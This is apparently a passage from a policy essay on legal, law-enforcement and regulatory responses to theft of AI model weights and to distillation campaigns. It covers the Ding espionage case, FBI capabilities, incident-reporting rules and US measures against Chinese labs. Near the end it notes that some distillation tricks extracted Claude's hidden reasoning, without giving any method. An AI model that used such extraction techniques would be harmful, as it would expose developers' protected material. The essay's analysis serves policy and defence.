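In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the material for the benefit of China. But on 20 August the judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

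The judge threw out the espionage counts against Ding. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with ten for ordinary trade-secret theft, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge found too little evidence of this for the period when Ding was taking the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. According to Mint, Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only later in 2023. An espionage conviction for stolen weights would therefore require evidence of what the thief was planning when copying them, and the charge might fail against a gang that steals first and looks for a buyer afterwards.

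*Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reports that prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison, while Ding argued that their case for this was speculative. On 1 September he was sentenced to one day less than a year. He must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). NDTV Profit reports that the standard range was only zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic and brazen" theft. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, which is hard to prove when the victim still has its files.

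Prosecutors convicted an insider who lived in California, but more than four years passed between his first upload and his sentence. The penalty is small compared with the value of a leading model, and it would hardly worry someone working safely from another country.

A civil lawsuit can move faster if the thief is within the court's reach. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can send federal officers to seize a laptop or disk without warning its owner, if an ordinary order would fail because the owner would hide or destroy the device. The company that asked for the seizure may not take part in the seizure, and the judge must hold a hearing within seven days. This procedure would work against an insider who had the lab's weights on a drive at home, but not against a server overseas.

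### A thief who stays abroad

American trade-secret law can cover a theft by foreigners if an act that furthered it took place in the United States. Copying weights from a Californian data centre should count. But a judgment helps the victim only if the thief has something a court can seize.

American courts can award damages against a foreign company that sells to Americans. In 2017, Motorola Solutions sued Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, for using stolen source code. In 2024, an appeals court upheld more than $400 million in trade-secret damages, including some for sales outside the United States. American law covered those foreign sales because Hytera had marketed the radios at American trade shows. A rival AI developer with American customers would face a similar risk if it ran a stolen model, provided the victim could prove where the model came from.

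Police can sometimes arrest a spy abroad who is out of reach at home. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer seeking American jet engine secrets, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet a source. Belgian police arrested him, and a US court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Such arrests are unusual, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* acknowledges that indictments of people in China are difficult to enforce.

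Even without an arrest, an indictment names the accused, shows other victims what to look for and makes foreign travel risky. Sanctions go further by freezing any assets under US jurisdiction and barring Americans from doing business with the person or company. A US sanctions order already covers cyber-enabled theft for commercial advantage. Sanctions can hurt a company that wants foreign customers and bank loans, but an intelligence agency needs neither from the United States.

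### What happens when the lab calls the FBI?

On 9 September 2026 the FBI published its first public cyber strategy, which offers victims specialist teams, intelligence about attackers and help evicting them. The FBI has 56 field offices and more than 20 cyber attachés at embassies. It promises to collect only evidence of the crime and to use the least intrusive method that will work.

The ordinary way to report an intrusion is to file an online complaint and then give the complaint number to the nearest field office, according to Barnes & Thornburg. This is a poor first step when a transfer will finish in 93 minutes. Mondaq suggests that, before any intrusion, companies choose an FBI contact and decide when they would call.

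In the first hour, the FBI can help most by preserving evidence. If the server belongs to an American provider, a request from the FBI obliges the provider to keep existing records for 90 days while investigators seek a warrant or court order. If the server is in another member country of the Budapest Convention, the FBI can use a network of police contacts who are on duty day and night to have the provider preserve the data quickly. But preserving a copy of the disk doesn't stop the thief from using the original, so the lab should still ask the hosting company to suspend the server.

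Obtaining the preserved data takes longer. In 2013 a US presidential review group estimated that American authorities took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. Other countries' response times to American requests vary widely. If the host government protects the thief, it may not answer at all.

The FBI has a team that works with banks to freeze fraudulent transfers, which it says returns hundreds of millions of dollars to victims each year, but it has no equivalent for stolen files.

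Large joint operations are also rare. Brett Leatherman, a senior FBI cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive that they happen about half a dozen times a year, although he expects many more. The FBI received about 860,000 internet crime complaints in 2024. One operation can help thousands of victims, so comparing the two numbers exaggerates the shortage, but a lab can't assume that an operation will target whoever stole from it.

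### What can a government do that a company may not?

A government can hack, and since 2016 US judges have been able to issue warrants to search computers remotely when the suspect has hidden their location. They can also authorise searches of hacked machines in five or more court districts. The FBI is expanding its programme for this kind of work, which it reserves for cases where traditional methods won't work.

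Two operations came close to what the security engineer has in mind. In 2021, after hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers, the FBI got a court's permission to enter hundreds of infected computers in the United States. It copied the hackers' malicious files as evidence and then deleted them, without telling the owners beforehand. In January 2025, the FBI announced that it had removed a Chinese surveillance program from more than 4,000 American computers. French police and Sekoia, a French security company, had found a way to make the program delete itself.

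In both operations, the FBI deleted something a hacker had added to each machine. Each deletion helped that machine's owner even if copies remained on other machines, but a thief needs only one copy of stolen weights. The machines were also in the United States, while the server in the lab's case is abroad. The FBI would normally ask the local police to act there, and they could seize the server under their own law.

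The FBI often relies on companies for information and technical help. The Record's *FBI releases first public cybersecurity strategy* cites an operation with Microsoft against Lumma, malware that steals passwords. In May 2025, Microsoft obtained a civil order to take over about 2,300 web addresses, while the Justice Department seized the criminals' control panel. A company can get much of the benefit of a counterattack this way without breaking into anything. According to MeriTalk, Leatherman said that when the FBI cannot arrest suspects, it aims to take their servers and money and dismantle their tools.

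Military operations can reach targets that the August 2026 programme excludes, such as a foreign intelligence agency. In 2020, while Microsoft was preparing its court case against Trickbot, US Cyber Command reportedly attacked the same network by sending infected computers a file that cut them off from the network's controllers. The two operations seem to have been independent. A president could order something similar against an agency that had stolen weights, and American spies might know where other copies of the weights were.

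A lab has no right to a government operation to recover or destroy its stolen weights, and it might never learn that one took place. Officials would weigh the model's importance against the risk of retaliation and of losing an intelligence source. No government is publicly known to have recovered or destroyed a stolen copy of a leading lab's weights, so we cannot estimate from past cases how often such operations would work.

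### Whom must the lab tell?

The table shows the main reporting rules as of December 2026. A theft can trigger more than one, and other laws apply if the intruder also took personal data.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does it cover stolen weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if an incident puts lives in imminent danger | Only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, or leads to a catastrophe |
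| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new state office for AI | 72 hours | Much the same as California, after amendments |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office | Five days for a serious security breach | Yes, it names the exfiltration of weights |
| US securities rules | Investors, in a public filing | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | If a reasonable investor would consider the theft important |
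| US rule for critical infrastructure, once in force | CISA | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes that an incident occurred | Probably, if the rule covers the lab |

SB 53 counts the exfiltration of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so the invented case would not qualify unless someone was hurt. A lab could lose its best model to a foreign army and not have to report the theft to California until then, when a warning would be much less useful. The law does require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, so the theft might expose a false claim about security.

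The EU code is much closer to what a potential victim of the stolen model would want. Signing it is voluntary, but gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. It is less clear whether losing 30% of a file counts as exfiltration, although a cautious lab would report it.

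The securities rules apply only to companies with public reporting duties, which have included Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026. The theft of Anthropic's best model would almost certainly matter to its investors. The same theft might be less important to Google's parent company, which has other large businesses. A company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether an incident is material, and the attorney general can postpone disclosure that would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

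A pending federal rule on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure could fill part of the American gap. Congress ordered the rule in 2022, and CISA proposed a version in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. The proposal covers incidents that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality, which fits the theft of a secret model well. Large technology companies would probably have to comply, but only once the final rule takes effect.

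None of these deadlines is short enough to help recover the file, but the reports can warn other labs about the same weakness and give governments time to prepare for misuse of the model.

### Why companies stay silent

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had breached OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but they did not tell the public or the FBI because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. They also saw no threat to national security, since they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

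The executives' reasoning had some basis, since the hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. But they judged the attacker's identity with far less information than the FBI could have gathered, and other labs lost a chance to check for the same intruder. Even now, most of the rules in the table would not clearly require OpenAI to report that breach, because no weights were taken.

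Leatherman says companies have become less willing to share information with the FBI over the past few years. He told Cybersecurity Dive that some doubt the FBI can help, while others fear it will pass what they say to regulators. He has seen outside lawyers take weeks to decide what a victim could tell the FBI, which gives the intruder time to get established in the network.

The lawyers have reason to be careful about what a company hands over. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, a court made the bank give its own forensic investigators' report to customers who were suing it. The FBI may also now run a victim's data through AI tools, and companies should consider this when deciding what to share, according to Mondaq. To reassure them, FBI officials have offered to accept anonymised information in some cases, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Anonymised information might be enough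 to warn other labs, but the FBI can hardly ask a foreign police force to preserve a server without giving the server's address.

A lab that reports stolen weights may also lose customers, face lawsuits and help its competitors, while most of the benefit of reporting goes to other people. This is a good reason to require labs to report any theft of a dangerous model's weights promptly and confidentially, even if nobody has been hurt.

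### The government's answer to distillation

The US government has said more about distillation than about stolen weights, perhaps because labs have publicly documented distillation. On 23 April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo accusing mainly Chinese organisations of industrial-scale distillation campaigns. He said distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

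In the memo, the administration commits to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate and developing good defensive practice with them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that it promises only to "explore a range of measures" on punishment. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would frighten Chinese labs.

Regulators can provide modest but useful help by making it easier for labs to coordinate. Competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, so labs' lawyers tend to limit what the labs share about fraudulent accounts. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published a statement that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing about cyber threats. An article in Just Security proposes a similar statement for distillation, followed by a legal exemption from Congress.

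The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies behind such campaigns and the resellers that supply their accounts. Officials would publish the list and decide whether to restrict these companies' and resellers' access to American technology through the Commerce Department's Entity List. The president could also choose whether to freeze their assets, which leaves room to bargain with a company that stops.

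In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese model makers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "core" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy in an advisory, CyberScoop reported. But by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

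Sanctions have drawbacks that may explain the delay. An article in Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List, then cutting off American cloud computing and sanctioning the individuals and resellers involved. It proposes freezing the labs' assets only if they carry on. The article warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that Chinese companies have escaped earlier listings by creating new subsidiaries within weeks. China's commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to "contain and suppress" its AI companies, NDTV Profit reported.

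The same article argues that technical defences can't change the labs' incentives, but more recent reporting suggests that they can at least slow the labs down. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because safeguards against distillation have improved. A US rule on access to overseas computing power, which took effect on 19 November, could delay the model further. If that reporting is right, better safeguards and tighter chip controls may be doing more to slow the labs than the accusations and threats.

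Congress also has gentler proposals. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes an October bill that would have the government's standards agency agree with industry on a definition of a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one.

The definition matters because it is debatable whether distillation is theft. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that a distiller never gets the weights or the source code. Copyright doesn't protect model output that lacks enough human authorship, and it is hard to call an answer a trade secret when any customer can buy it. Sokhansanj thinks the CFAA provides a stronger legal basis when a banned company comes back with false identities or other people's credentials, and would concentrate on that conduct. He fears that treating answers as property would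 let a few large labs stop others from learning from their models, even though the labs trained those models on other people's work.

Sokhansanj also argues that the danger from distillation is unproven. In its February figures, Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to Moonshot or MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models were among China's best. This may mean distillation contributes little to a leading model. He wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test whether distillation transfers dangerous abilities or strips away safeguards, and whether freely available models already provide the same help.

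Part of this argument is weaker than it was in July. Anthropic's September report attributed far more exchanges to DeepSeek than its February report did, and some of the tricks it described did extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj had conceded that a trade-secret claim would be stronger if distillers could get such material, but he saw no evidence then that they could. The delays at Z.ai also suggest that Claude's answers had some value. But neither the number of exchanges nor a late product launch shows how much a model gained from distillation, and the agencies need that evidence to support their claim that distillation is the core of China's strategy. The tests Sokhansanj proposes would be a better basis for sanctions than the number of exchanges.
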